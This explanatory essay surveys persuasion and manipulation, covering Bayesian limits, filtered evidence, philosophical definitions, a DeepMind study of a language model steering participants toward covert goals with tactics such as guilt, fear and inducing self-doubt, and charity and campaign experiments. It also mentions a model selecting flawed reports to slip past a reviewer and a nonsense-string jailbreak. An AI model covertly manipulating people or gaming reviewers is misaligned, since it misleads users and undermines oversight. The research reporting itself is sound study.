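A prosecutor wins 60 percent of cases before a judge who knows that 70 percent of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the test used as evidence to produce convictions. Exactly half of the defendants the test identifies as guilty are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict.

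The judge gains nothing from this investigation. Acquitting everybody would give the right verdict in 70 of 100 cases. With the investigation, the judge correctly convicts 30 people and correctly acquits 40, which is also 70 right verdicts.

The strategy is fragile because it brings the judge exactly to the threshold. If the judge actually required a probability of 0.51, the same test would never secure a conviction. The economist Matthew Robertson extends the model to a judge who especially dislikes convicting the innocent, and finds that the prosecutor's success depends on knowing precisely how strong that dislike is. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers an inexperienced prosecutor who doesn't know how common guilt is, facing an experienced judge who does.

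The prosecutor also benefits from having to report honestly. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies cases where the person who commissions an official report can sometimes replace it with any message. Suppose the judge can't tell when the prosecutor has done this. If the prosecutor can do it with probability above 3/7, no report of guilt can raise the judge's probability of guilt to 0.5, however good the official investigation is, and the conviction rate falls to zero.

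### A limit on how often persuasion can work

The prosecutor's 60 percent is an instance of a general limit. Let p be the listener's prior for some claim, and let q be the probability, as the listener sees it, of ending up with a belief of t or more. In those cases the final belief is at least t, and in all others it is at least zero, so the average final belief is at least q × t. But the average has to equal p. Therefore

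q ≤ p / t.

With p = 0.3 and t = 0.5, the speaker can succeed at most 60 percent of the time. The speaker can make the same listener 95 percent sure at most about 32 percent of the time.

A second limit applies when the claim is false. Among the occasions when a listener reaches a belief of t or more, the claim can be false at most a fraction 1 − t of the time. The chance of convincing the listener when the claim is false is therefore at most p(1 − t) / (t(1 − p)). For a prior of 0.3, the limits are:

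| Belief the speaker needs | Highest overall success rate | Highest success rate when the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 60% | 43% |
| 0.75 | 40% | 14% |
| 0.95 | 32% | 2.3% |
| 0.99 | 30% | 0.4% |

A speaker who needs the listener to be only slightly convinced can succeed with falsehoods almost half the time. As the required confidence, t, rises, success depends increasingly on the claim being true. A listener facing a high-stakes or irreversible decision therefore has good reason to demand a high t, but this also makes a speaker with a true but surprising claim more likely to fail if the available evidence is weak.

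The limit q ≤ p / t holds for any method of communication, including a long conversation in which the speaker adapts to each reply and can stop when the listener is most convinced. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove the related result that a speaker who can't commit to honest reporting never gains more from communicating than one who can.

A particular text can still be irresistible. In the prosecutor's case, a report that points to guilt convinces the judge every time. But the judge can receive such a report only so often, because it would stop being convincing if the prosecutor could produce it more often for innocent defendants.

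These percentages are the listener's own expectations. They match what happens only if the listener has an accurate prior and understands how the speaker chooses what to say. A listener who mistakes a salesman for a neutral expert can follow Bayes' rule perfectly and still be misled every time.

### Texts selected because they persuade

LessWrong's *Filtered Evidence* defines filtered evidence as evidence that someone selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis. Any text found by searching for persuasive arguments is filtered evidence. If a speaker would have produced the same text E whether a hypothesis H was true or false, then P(E | H) equals P(E | not H). The likelihood ratio is therefore one, and a listener who knows this stays at the prior, regardless of the text's style, confidence or apparent fairness.

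The reviewer in the earlier example catches 98 percent of ordinary flawed reports but passes 87 percent of those that a model has picked from a hundred flawed drafts. If half of all reports are sound, and sound reports always look fine, an ordinary report that looks fine has a 98 percent chance of being sound. Under the same assumptions, if the model picks each flawed report from a hundred flawed drafts, a rational reviewer who knows this should give a report that looks fine only a 54 percent chance of being sound. To judge a report, the reviewer needs to know how many drafts the model wrote as well as the report's contents.

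Selection can also make true facts weak evidence. Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 80 percent of the time. If someone flips it ten times and gets ten heads, that result is about 110 times as likely with the biased coin as with the fair one. But if someone flips it a hundred times and shows you genuine videos of only ten flips that landed heads, you learn almost nothing about which coin it is, because even a fair coin would nearly always land heads at least ten times.

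Details that the listener can check are stronger evidence than a bare assertion when the speaker could not have supplied them if the claim were false. A suspect will say that he was in another city whether or not he was. But if he names a hotel, and its records and cameras confirm that he was there, his motive for naming it hardly matters. An alibi that passes this check is no weaker for having been picked from a million candidates, provided that a false one could not have passed.

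### What silence reveals

A listener can also learn from what a speaker leaves out. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analyses a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and earns more the more he sells. He can withhold any of the data but can't misreport it, and the buyer can detect when he is holding something back. Milgrom proves that in equilibrium, when both sides respond sensibly to each other, the salesman discloses everything relevant to the purchase.

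A simple version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose quality runs from 1 to 10, with each grade equally common. If buyers assume that a silent seller has an average product, a 5.5, then every seller with a 6 or better will speak up. Buyers then know that silent sellers have grades from 1 to 5, which average 3, so the 4s and 5s speak up too. The remaining grades average 2, so the 3s speak up. In the end, only sellers with the lowest grade have nothing to gain by speaking, and buyers assume that any silent seller has a 1. Milgrom calls this attitude "extreme skepticism".

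He also considers a buyer who can take in only k of the N pieces of data. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the k most favourable pieces, and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst one reported. This assumption protects the buyer even though the salesman chooses everything the buyer sees. For example, ten good test results are impressive if eleven tests were run, but may count heavily against the product if a thousand were.

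The protection depends on the listener knowing N. Milgrom notes that his model lets the buyer verify a statement like "I have reported everything I know". He suggests treating the amount of data as random and unverifiable, but leaves that case aside. Someone who reads a polished argument usually can't tell whether it was the writer's first attempt or the best of ten thousand, so they have less reason to be suspicious when the writer doesn't mention failed drafts.

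### What real readers lack

Real readers therefore often don't know how the text was selected, which is the fact these results depend on most. Even a speaker in plain view can be hard to interpret. An essay in Phenomenal World describes someone who flips a fair coin, looks at it, and says with a slight grin, "You might want to think about heads." The grin may be a hint, a trick, or a double bluff aimed at a listener who expects a trick. To apply Bayes' rule, the listener needs a probability for each of these, and a speaker who can predict the listener's guesses can exploit them.

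Real readers also have limited time and make mistakes. Schwarz, in *Higher-order evidence and non-ideal rationality*, distinguishes responding badly to evidence from being unsure what one's evidence is. He notes that statistical data are often hard to evaluate, and that someone who has evaluated them correctly may then receive misleading evidence that they made a mistake. A persuader can exploit this by making a careful reader doubt a correct calculation, without disputing the data.

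Finally, real readers don't know everything their beliefs imply. The ideal listener does, and gives probability one to every logical and mathematical truth from the start. Most people would learn something if you told them that 8,051 is not a prime number because it equals 83 × 97, and they could check it in a minute, but the ideal listener would already know it. A deductive argument, which only draws out what its premises already imply, can therefore persuade only a listener who falls short of the ideal.

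This makes argument useful, but it also gives a speaker a new way to be selective. Our beliefs have far more implications than we could work out, and a speaker can point to the ones that favour one side. A listener may check every step and find it valid, yet still end up with a lopsided view because the speaker left out the implications that favour the other side. An ideal listener would already have taken all the implications into account.

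If experimenters randomly assign people to read a case for or against a policy, and tell them that a writer produced it to order, ideal listeners would change their views only as far as the checkable content and the quality of the best available case justified. Real readers may change theirs further, so a measured shift in agreement may reflect good reasons they had not thought of, or a failure to allow for how the writer chose which reasons to present.

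## When does persuasion give reasons, and when does it manipulate?

Counting how many readers changed their minds doesn't show what changed them. In *The New Rhetoric*, first published in 1958, Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca try to separate giving reasons from other ways of winning agreement by looking at the audience a speaker has in mind. They hold that argument is always relative to an audience, because it aims to win the agreement of the people it addresses. They call an argument persuasive if it claims validity only for a particular audience, such as the members of one party, and convincing if it presumes to win over every rational being. They call this ideal group the *universal audience*.

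*Perelman's Universal Audience* (2002) quotes a passage in which the universal audience's agreement is "a matter, not of fact, but of right", so no poll could establish it. Philosophers know that few people will read their work, but they think that anyone who understands their reasons will have to accept their conclusions. An argument like that is close to what Wainwright means by a probative argument.

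A speaker who appeals to a universal audience has to imagine who counts as rational. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca concede, in a line quoted by Mere Rhetoric (2016), that an outsider can regard any speaker's universal audience as another particular one. *Perelman's Universal Audience* discusses an April 1999 open letter to Jack Straw, the British Home Secretary, from someone tortured by General Pinochet's regime in Chile before 1988. Britain's Law Lords had ruled that Pinochet could not face trial in Britain for torture committed before 1988, when British law first covered torture abroad. The law was supposed to represent the view of all reasonable people, but the writer appealed against it to the conscience of every human being. Both sides could invoke the universal audience, so invoking it could not settle which of them was right.

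The distinction also sorts arguments by how broad an audience they aim to reach, not by whether they are honest. A nurse who explains a treatment to a devout patient in terms of the patient's faith is addressing a particular audience, and may be completely candid. A demagogue can address all of humanity. We need an account of manipulation to explain what the demagogue does wrong.

### Bypassing, tricking and hiding

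Suppose Irving has given Tonya reasons to adopt his plan but failed to persuade her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists ten things he might try next, including charming her, exaggerating the plan's advantages, making her feel guilty, nagging her, threatening to sulk, and making her doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his. People ordinarily call all of these manipulation, but philosophers have struggled to find a definition that covers them without also covering harmless behaviour.

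Manipulation can work through a person's reasoning, although one popular idea is that it bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would fit that idea if it worked as well as people imagine, because a hidden message would make someone buy a drink without any thought. But none of Irving's tactics bypasses Tonya's thinking completely. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) describes a politician who privately doubts that God exists and quotes Scripture to win religious voters. His plan works only if the voters infer from his apparent faith that he is like them and deserves their support.

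A defender could broaden the definition to include any influence that isn't rational. It would then cover graphic pictures of what smoking does to the lungs. It would also cover wearing a suit to a job interview, since the employer learns little from the suit about what the applicant is like on other days.

Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is a kind of trickery. On his account, beliefs should ideally be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters most for the choice at hand. A manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of these ideals, as the manipulator understands them. This fits Iago, who fills Othello with false beliefs and unwarranted jealousy. It also explains why frightening people isn't always manipulative, since someone who warns of a real danger is trying to produce fear that suits the situation.

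Pressure is harder for Noggle to explain. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes a husband who cooks horribly and threatens to hurt himself unless his wife eats his food. He needn't be deceiving her. In 2025 Noggle extended his theory to cover such cases, arguing that pressure gets people to act against their better judgment, which is also a mistake. But the wife may sensibly judge that eating a bad lunch is better than risking an injury, in which case she isn't acting against her better judgment.

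*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally influencing people's decisions by covertly targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Its essential feature is that the influence is hidden, meaning that the target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. This explains why people feel "played" when they find out. On this view, a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level is plausibly manipulating its customers, though perhaps justifiably, while one that prints nutrition labels is not.

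Nagging is a counterexample, because a teenager who nags for a new phone is open about both the method and the aim. Susser and colleagues suspect that in most cases of open guilt-tripping or temptation, the manipulator has tried to hide the strategy and failed. Once the target notices the influence, they can take it into account like any other. Many guilt trips may be failed attempts to hide a strategy, but the teenager wasn't trying to hide anything. Klenk argues in *(Online) manipulation* that manipulation is sometimes overt and that a good definition has to allow for this.

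### Manipulating with good reasons

Gorin rejects an assumption these accounts share, that someone who offers only good reasons can't be manipulating. He starts from the philosopher Claudia Mills, who wrote that manipulators disguise bad reasons as good ones, and that they judge reasons by how well they work, not by how good they are. Gorin points out that the second claim can be true of someone when the first isn't, because a person who cares only about what works will use whichever reasons work best, including good ones.

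In his example, someone plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months and needs you to believe it. Until then, they give you sensible advice, persuade you with sound arguments, make true claims that you can easily check, and criticise other people for lying. Just before the two months are up, the person has to leave the country for good and never tells the lie. You have spent two months forming true beliefs for good reasons. But if you later read their journal and discovered the plan, you could reasonably conclude that you had been manipulated throughout.

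One might reply that you held at least one false belief, since you thought your adviser was honest, and that the plan was designed to make you think so. The case would then be ordinary trickery carried out with unusual patience. In a similar example from Klenk, a politician who doesn't care about the environment gives good arguments for protecting it and wins office. One might say that the voters broke a rule against acting on insincere appeals. Klenk answers that this comes close to defining manipulation as getting people to break a rule against being manipulated. He thinks the fault lies in how the politician chose her arguments.

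On Klenk's own account, manipulators are indifferent to whether their influence reveals reasons to the other person. His test is to ask what the influencer would have done if the chosen method had revealed no reasons. A rational persuader would have looked for another method, while a manipulator would have gone ahead as long as it still worked. Klenk compares this indifference to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt calls bullshit, speech produced without regard for whether it is true. Klenk used to call the fault carelessness, but explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that the word made people think of lazy manipulators instead of scheming ones.

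Klenk's account explains why nagging, emotional blackmail and the cafeteria case are manipulative, since in each the influencer picks whatever gets results. It also covers people who get what they want by sulking without planning to. It has more trouble with the job applicant, who wears a suit because suits help people get hired and has probably never asked whether it reveals a reason to hire anyone. Klenk could accept that this is manipulation and say that nothing is wrong with it, as he does for some of the ways lovers influence each other.

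If he is right, you can't tell whether a text is manipulative just by reading it. Two people could send identical letters, and only one of them might be manipulating the reader.

### Three difficult cases

The accounts disagree about whether it is manipulation to list dozens of true facts on one side of a question, to give a sound proof only because it gets people to agree, or to use a meaningless string of characters to make a language model comply with a request.

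| Account | One-sided facts | Sound proof | Meaningless string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | No | No | Yes, if the model reasons |
| Trickery | Only if the writer thinks the resulting belief or attention is faulty | No | Unclear |
| Hidden influence | Only if the reader is unaware of the selection | No, as it exploits no weakness | Yes, if the model makes decisions |
| Indifference | Yes, if the writer cared only about the effect | Yes | Yes, if the model can respond to reasons |

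One-sided facts are the most common case in practice. In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Breakey (2023) imagines Anna arguing with Bob about abortion. She knows some facts about fetal development that would make Bob wary of her strongly pro-choice position. She thinks the facts don't justify that wariness, so she deliberately leaves them out. Everything she says is accurate, and she sincerely believes her conclusion is true and justified.

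Anna is hard to fault under Noggle's 1996 account, because she is leading Bob to a belief she thinks is correct. Breakey says she is still manipulating him. Bob presumably wants to decide on all the evidence he would consider relevant, and Anna's method would fail if she told him what she was doing.

Breakey makes an exception when the listener has a compelling reason to expect omissions. Lawyers, salespeople and campaigning politicians may present one side because everybody knows this is their job. A speaker with only a few minutes may also leave out objections to fit in what they consider the strongest points. The same list of facts can therefore be fair in a court speech and manipulative in a conversation between friends. An AI system that people consult as a neutral adviser is more like the friend, even if its owner told it to argue for one side.

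The accounts differ most over the sound proof. The reader follows valid steps from true premises and reaches a true belief for the right reasons, so the persuasion can be faulted only under an account that depends on how the arguer chose the proof.

Klenk considers an extreme version in which you can influence Mr Spock, the logical character from *Star Trek*, only by sending him written proofs. Every available method reveals reasons, so the counterfactual test seems to imply that you can't manipulate him. Klenk thinks this is the wrong result, and adds the condition that whatever method the influencer had chosen would have revealed reasons to the target. An influencer who fails either condition is manipulating. But it's hard to see how this helps, since every method you could choose with Spock would satisfy the new condition too.

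Perhaps Spock is safe from manipulation by proof, however cynical his correspondent. A proof that passes his checks, like the suspect's alibi, is no weaker because of the motive for offering it. The motive does matter for predicting the next message. If his correspondent found another way to influence him, Spock should not expect that message to contain a proof.

The meaningless string, like the special characters in Rajpal's example, gives the model no reason to comply. It is a better example of bypassing reason than subliminal advertising, which mostly doesn't work. Whether it is manipulation depends on whether a language model has reasoning to bypass. Someone who thinks of the model as a complicated function would say the attacker exploited a software fault.

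### Turning the distinction into a measurement

AI developers need working definitions of rational persuasion and manipulation before philosophers agree on them. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) defines both for the text an AI system produces. Rationally persuasive and manipulative outputs are both likely to shape, reinforce or change people's beliefs, preferences or behaviour. Rationally persuasive outputs do this by providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative outputs do it by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making or autonomy.

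Neither definition requires an intention. This avoids the question of whether a language model has intentions, but it also leaves out the feature that Klenk and Gorin consider decisive. Under these definitions, a good argument counts as rational persuasion even if a model selected it purely for its effect.

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish between harm in the process of persuasion and harm in its outcome. Rational persuasion can have a harmful outcome, as when someone follows good advice and gives a child a nutritious meal, not knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. They also admit that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is "hard to sustain in practice". A fitness coach, for instance, may cite sound evidence about exercise and shame a client about their body in the same conversation.

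Google DeepMind based nine studies of the model Gemini 3 Pro on this framework. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports the results from 10,101 participants: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India. The studies covered public policy, personal finance and health. Participants rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic, and then answered again. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one instead of rating a view.

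The researchers randomly assigned about a third of the participants to each of these conditions:

- **Explicit steering:** participants exchanged at least five rounds of messages with a model that had a covert goal and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics.
- **Non-explicit steering:** the model had the same kind of covert goal, but its instructions didn't mention manipulative tactics and told it not to deceive participants or invent misinformation.
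- **Flip cards:** participants read cards favouring one side and did not talk to an AI.

To see whether people would act on their new opinions, the researchers then invited them to do things like sign a petition, donate part of their bonus to a campaign group, invest it in a fund, or spend it on a trial of a food supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, and participants learned this afterwards.

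The researchers measured process and outcome separately. To measure process, they had another language model search the public policy conversations for eight manipulative cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, disparaging other groups, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. At least one cue appeared in 30.3 percent of responses under explicit steering and in 8.8 percent under non-explicit steering, where the model had no instructions to use these tactics.

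If the cues were what changed people's minds, explicit steering should have been far more effective. In public policy, both versions of the model changed beliefs and won petition signatures more often than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two versions. In finance, explicit steering was better at strengthening views that people already leaned towards, but not at reversing views or getting people to invest their bonus. The exception was health, where explicit steering reversed more people's preferences than either alternative, and the model without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening preferences.

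Individual cues gave mixed results too. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change them where it disparaged other groups or made people doubt their surroundings. No cue was significantly associated with what people did afterwards. These are only correlations. The model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting, which would make those appeals look ineffective even if they helped a little.

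The cues may have added so little partly because ordinary information already persuades well. Akbulut and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the amount of factual information in a model's answers mattered more than personalisation or model size.

The eight cues also miss some manipulation that philosophers describe. A response can mislead by listing twenty true facts and omitting a twenty-first, yet contain none of the cues. In every conversation under non-explicit steering, the model was pursuing a goal it had not disclosed, so anyone who thinks hidden aims make influence manipulative would put the rate far above 8.8 percent. The cues may also count some responses that aren't manipulative, since an appeal to fear can be a fair warning.

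Outcomes in India also differed significantly from those in the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so an estimate of how persuadable people are in one country may not hold in another.

### What a search for assent rewards

Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than "manipulative efficacy" because a change of belief may come from good reasons, manipulative cues or both. A search that scores texts by the assent they win has the same problem, and it will select high-scoring texts whichever of these produced the assent.

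Suppose someone searching for a way to win support for a new water tax tests two drafts. One gives costs that readers can check, and 62 percent of its readers agree with the tax. The other contains a made-up deadline, and 64 percent agree. The search keeps the second draft because it selects only for agreement, so it would have kept the first if 65 percent of readers had agreed after reading that one.

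By Klenk's test, the searcher is manipulating in both cases, even when the winning text is honest. The search would have chosen the table of costs for its 65 percent score even if the table had revealed no reasons. Which kind of text wins depends on what the generator produces and what the readers respond to. The search will tend to select evidence if readers are hard to move without it, and text that exploits a weakness if they have one.

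A search that rewards only agreement does not distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation. The searcher could subtract points for manipulative cues, which would penalize the invented deadline if the detector flagged it, but a draft that left out the tax's main drawback would lose no points. To reward reasons, the score has to measure something besides agreement, such as whether the claims are true, whether anything important is missing, or whether readers agree less often when the conclusion is false.

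## Have people ever found an argument that convinces everyone?

Philosophers have been writing arguments and testing them on one another for about 2,400 years. Preachers, politicians and advertisers have been trying to persuade people for at least as long, with larger audiences and more money. Until recently, hardly any of them carefully counted how many people they convinced, so the search was sloppy. But they tried an enormous number of texts, and they had strong reasons to keep and copy any that convinced everyone.

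The philosopher Robert Nozick joked that his colleagues might need arguments "so powerful they set up reverberations in the brain", so that anyone who refused the conclusion would die. In *Knockdown Arguments*, Ballantyne (2013) starts from this joke and asks whether philosophy has any arguments whose conclusions a reasonable person must accept.

### Knockdown arguments

The leading metaphysicians David Lewis and Peter van Inwagen both thought philosophy had almost no arguments that convince everyone. Lewis warned that readers who wanted knockdown arguments for his theories would "go away disappointed". Van Inwagen said no philosophical argument seems compelling to all qualified philosophers. They allowed a few exceptions for what van Inwagen calls minor theses. One is Edmund Gettier's 1963 demonstration that a justified true belief may not be knowledge, as when someone reads the correct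 time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier.

Ballantyne calls an argument knockdown if anyone who understood it, and had no reason to doubt that they understood it, would be strongly irrational not to accept its conclusion on the basis of its premises. He includes the condition about doubt because someone might understand an argument perfectly but have good reason to believe, wrongly, that they have just swallowed a hallucinogenic cactus. He says "strongly" because it is slightly irrational to reject even a weak argument for no reason. He prefers this test to counting experts because all the experts might share a bias in favour of a terrible argument, or one of them might never have heard of a good one.

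A knockdown argument in this sense may fail to persuade a stubborn audience, and its conclusion may be false. Ballantyne thinks nineteenth-century physicists probably had knockdown arguments for the ether, a substance that was supposed to carry light waves but does not exist.

Ballantyne also argues against van Inwagen, who believes that geologists have knockdown arguments that the continents move. If they do, there is also a knockdown argument that something moves, which the philosopher Zeno denied. Similarly, historians can establish that the jazz pianist Oscar Peterson was born in 1925, so the world did not begin five minutes ago. *On Knockdown Arguments*, a 2015 reply to Ballantyne, objects that an argument can be knockdown in science but beg the question in philosophy. A historian who produces Peterson's birth certificate can assume that the past is real, but that assumption begs the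 question against someone who doubts it. The objection seems right about persuasion, and it also applies to Moore's proof with his two hands. Ballantyne could still be right that the doubter is irrational.

### An audience with unlimited time and chalk

Van Inwagen proposed a test of arguments that doesn't depend on how stubborn real philosophers are. As Hu explains in *Must a Successful Argument Convert an Ideal Audience?*, van Inwagen imagines two people of the highest possible intelligence and honesty debating in front of "ideal agnostics", who are just as clever, have no opinion on the question and don't want either answer to be true. Everyone has unlimited time and patience. An argument succeeds if its defender can use it to convince this audience of the conclusion while the opponent does everything possible to prevent it. The audience resembles Perelman's universal audience, except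 that van Inwagen gives its members the background beliefs of our own time and culture, so an argument could succeed today and fail in another century.

He used the test on the argument from evil, which says that a good and all-powerful God would not allow the suffering we see. In the Gifford Lectures' summary of *The Problem of Evil and the Argument from Evil* (2002), the critic replies with a story in which God exists and suffering results from the misuse of free will. If the agnostics conclude that the story may be true for all anyone knows, they remain agnostic and the argument fails.

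This makes the critic's job much easier than the defender's. Van Inwagen had rejected a harsher test, which required an argument to convert a determined opponent, because he doubted that any argument for a substantive philosophical conclusion could pass it. Fischer and Tognazzini, in *Evil and Philosophical Failure*, object that all such arguments seem to fail his own test too. Van Inwagen would probably agree, since Daly, in *Persistent Philosophical Disagreement*, quotes him as saying that he knows of no successful argument for a substantive thesis. But if all such arguments fail, saying that the argument from evil fails is not much of a criticism of it.

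Sarah McGrath and Thomas Kelly raised a different problem, which Hu reconstructs. The best argument one could hope for proceeds by obviously valid steps from premises that everybody knows. Perfect reasoners would already have drawn its conclusion, so none of them could be agnostic about it. With nobody to convert, the argument would fail the test, even though it plainly deserves to pass.

Hu replies that even a perfect logician draws a conclusion only after thinking of the premises together. You may know that flowers are the reproductive organs of plants, and that people put flowers on graves, without noticing that people put the reproductive organs of plants on graves. McGrath and Kelly can answer that agnostics with unlimited patience would go through every combination. Someone who knows 10,000 facts can choose three of them in about 167 billion ways, a large but finite number. Hu suggests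 that the agnostics might receive their unlimited patience only when the debate begins, which rescues the test but makes the audience a little more like us.

### What philosophers agree about

Nobody can assemble van Inwagen's audience, but it is possible to ask actual philosophers what they believe. Chalmers (2014), in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, reports the results of the 2009 PhilPapers Survey, which went to about 2,000 philosophers in 99 leading departments. About 47 percent of them replied. The survey had thirty questions, and on 23 of them the most popular answer got less than 60 percent. Here are some of the results, counting people who only leaned towards a view:

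| Question | Most popular answer | Main alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an external world we can know about? | Yes, 82% | Scepticism 5%, idealism 4% |
| Does God exist? | No, 73% | Yes, 15% |
| Is free will compatible with determinism? | Yes, 59% | We have free will and it is incompatible, 14%; no free will, 12% |
| What makes actions right? | Duties and rules, 26% | Consequences 24%, virtue 18% |

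The external world was the only subject on which more than 80 percent of philosophers agreed. One in twenty was still a sceptic about it, despite the arguments of Moore and many others against scepticism.

A survey like this exaggerates the disagreement somewhat, because people stop asking questions that everyone answers the same way. Chalmers therefore prefers to look at old questions and check whether people have since agreed on the answers. In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert listed 23 open problems. By the time Chalmers wrote, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten and partly solved another seven, and they agreed about the solutions. Philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of the problems in Bertrand Russell's 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy*.

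Chalmers's explanation is that mathematicians start from axioms that hardly any of them will deny, while philosophical arguments nearly always need a premise that an opponent can easily reject. Suppose someone argues that if the laws of physics settle everything we do, nobody is free; that the laws do settle everything we do; and that therefore nobody is free. A reader who is sure that people are free can conclude instead that the first premise is false. According to the survey, most philosophers do reject it. They have learned what their view commits them to, but they still hold it.

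Mathematics comes closest to having universally compelling arguments, at least for people who can follow a proof and accept the axioms. Even there, some people remain unconvinced. Van Inwagen once thought he had seen a conclusive argument for Church's Thesis, a claim about what can be computed, but gave up that opinion when he learned that the distinguished logician László Kalmár was unconvinced. More importantly, mathematicians can't choose what they convince people of. They can't prove that 8,051 is prime, for example, because it equals 83 × 97.

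Chalmers notes that the most able philosophers disagree about the big questions roughly as much as other philosophers do. This counts against the suggestion that good arguments already exist and only less able readers miss them. But he doesn't conclude that philosophical arguments would fail to convince ideal reasoners, since humans are too far from ideal for their disagreements to show this.

### A prize for changing what people do

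Philosophers rarely test their arguments on random members of the public. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and two colleagues did, and found that moving stories about children rescued by charities made people give more, but ordinary philosophical arguments for giving did not. The arguments might have been bad, so in 2019 Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman offered a $1,000 prize, half of it for a charity, to whoever could write one that worked. They wanted philosophical arguments without narratives, named individuals or vivid emotional appeals.

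They received 90 entries and chose 20 that seemed promising and varied. Schwitzgebel's report, *Contest Winner! A Philosophical Argument That Effectively Convinces Research Participants to Donate* (2020), describes two rounds of testing. In the first, about 2,500 people each read one argument. They were told that one participant in ten would receive an extra $10, and they decided in advance how much of it to give to one of six charities if chosen. Average donations ranged from $2.22 for the worst argument to $3.54 for the best. Most of that difference could easily have been luck.

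The five leading arguments went into a second round with new readers, about 335 for each, while 471 others read part of a school physics textbook. The physics readers gave $2.58 on average. The averages for the five arguments were all higher, between $3.32 and $3.98.

Peter Singer and Matthew Lindauer won. They argued that $25 can prevent a child in a poor country from going blind from trachoma, an eye infection. Most of us, they wrote, would pay $25,000 or more to save our own child's sight, and the suffering of a stranger's child surely matters more than a thousandth as much. The other finalists took different approaches. One asked readers whether they would push a button that gave them $10 and exposed four children to malaria, and argued that keeping $10 that could buy the children mosquito nets is much the same. The experimenters couldn't statistically distinguish any finalist from the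 others.

An extra $1.40 is an increase of more than half, which would be a large gain for a fundraiser. But people who read the winning argument still kept about $6 of every $10, so it was far from irresistible.

Schwitzgebel, Cushman and two colleagues later tested all 90 entries on 8,982 people, in *Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving*. The best argument brought in $4.88, against $3.40 for the others, Schwitzgebel reported in *What types of argument convince people* (2024). About 100 people read each argument, so some of that lead must be luck. If all 90 had been equally good, the top one would typically have finished about 75 cents ahead by chance. Its lead was $1.48, so it was probably better than most, but by less than that amount.

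This argument includes a promise that reading it "will change you" and a claim that a $5 mosquito net can save a life. One net might, but the charity evaluator GiveWell puts the average cost of saving a life this way at several thousand dollars. Arguments that mentioned children did about 50 cents better than those that didn't. Those that answered objections did slightly worse, although the features studied overlapped too much to be sure which ones caused the differences. Van Inwagen's agnostics would insist on hearing the objections, but the online participants, who had no critic present, apparently didn't mind their absence.

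The effect may not last. A commenter who teaches philosophy wrote that several students had started giving to charity after reading Singer, but those he followed up with had stopped once the semester ended.

### Campaigns and parallel shifts

Political campaigns have far more practice at persuading people. In a typical field experiment, researchers choose at random which voters a campaign will visit, phone or write to, and later ask everyone whom they support. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 such experiments. Its best estimate of the average effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. The paper also reported nine new experiments, and their average effect was also estimated at zero.

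There were some exceptions. Campaigns could persuade people months before the vote, but the effect had worn off by Election Day, as Mother Jones noted in a commentary on the findings. Campaigns also did better when they put unusual effort into finding persuadable voters. *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (2017), a brief by Kalla and Broockman, describes how the organisation Working America ran early experiments to find out who was open to its message, then concentrated on those people. In one state this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polls, experience and intuition. Working America was also searching, but for receptive voters rather than a universally persuasive message.

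In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), the political scientist Alexander Coppock examined many survey experiments in which people read information or arguments about a policy and then gave their opinions. Most messages had small effects in the direction the message favoured, and the effects were similar for Democrats and Republicans, and for other groups whose opinions began far apart. He found little sign that people who dislike a message react by moving away from it. These findings count against two possible explanations for an average effect of zero: that voters can't be moved at all, and that partisans move in opposite directions and cancel out.

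His results are compatible with Kalla and Broockman's. Survey participants read the message because the experimenter gives it to them, and they usually answer questions about it right afterwards. They may also have thought little about the policy they are judging. A voter in a November election, by contrast, can go by the candidates' party labels and has heard from both sides for months.

A much larger study, published in 2024, found less even effects. Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and many colleagues tested eleven ways of encouraging concern about climate change on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Making climate change feel closer to home strengthened beliefs the most, by 2.3 percent. Writing a letter to someone in a future generation increased support for climate policies the most, by 2.6 percent. Gloomy information raised willingness to share a message on social media by 12.1 percent.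 None of the eleven made people do more of a tedious task that paid for planting trees, and several made them do less. The effects were largely limited to people who weren't already sceptical about climate change. Coppock's pattern may therefore hold better between parties or age groups than between people who accept the claim at issue and people who reject it.

### The same small push for everyone

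When a text shifts every group's views in the same direction by about the same amount, its effect is universal in a sense, but it may still leave most readers unconvinced.

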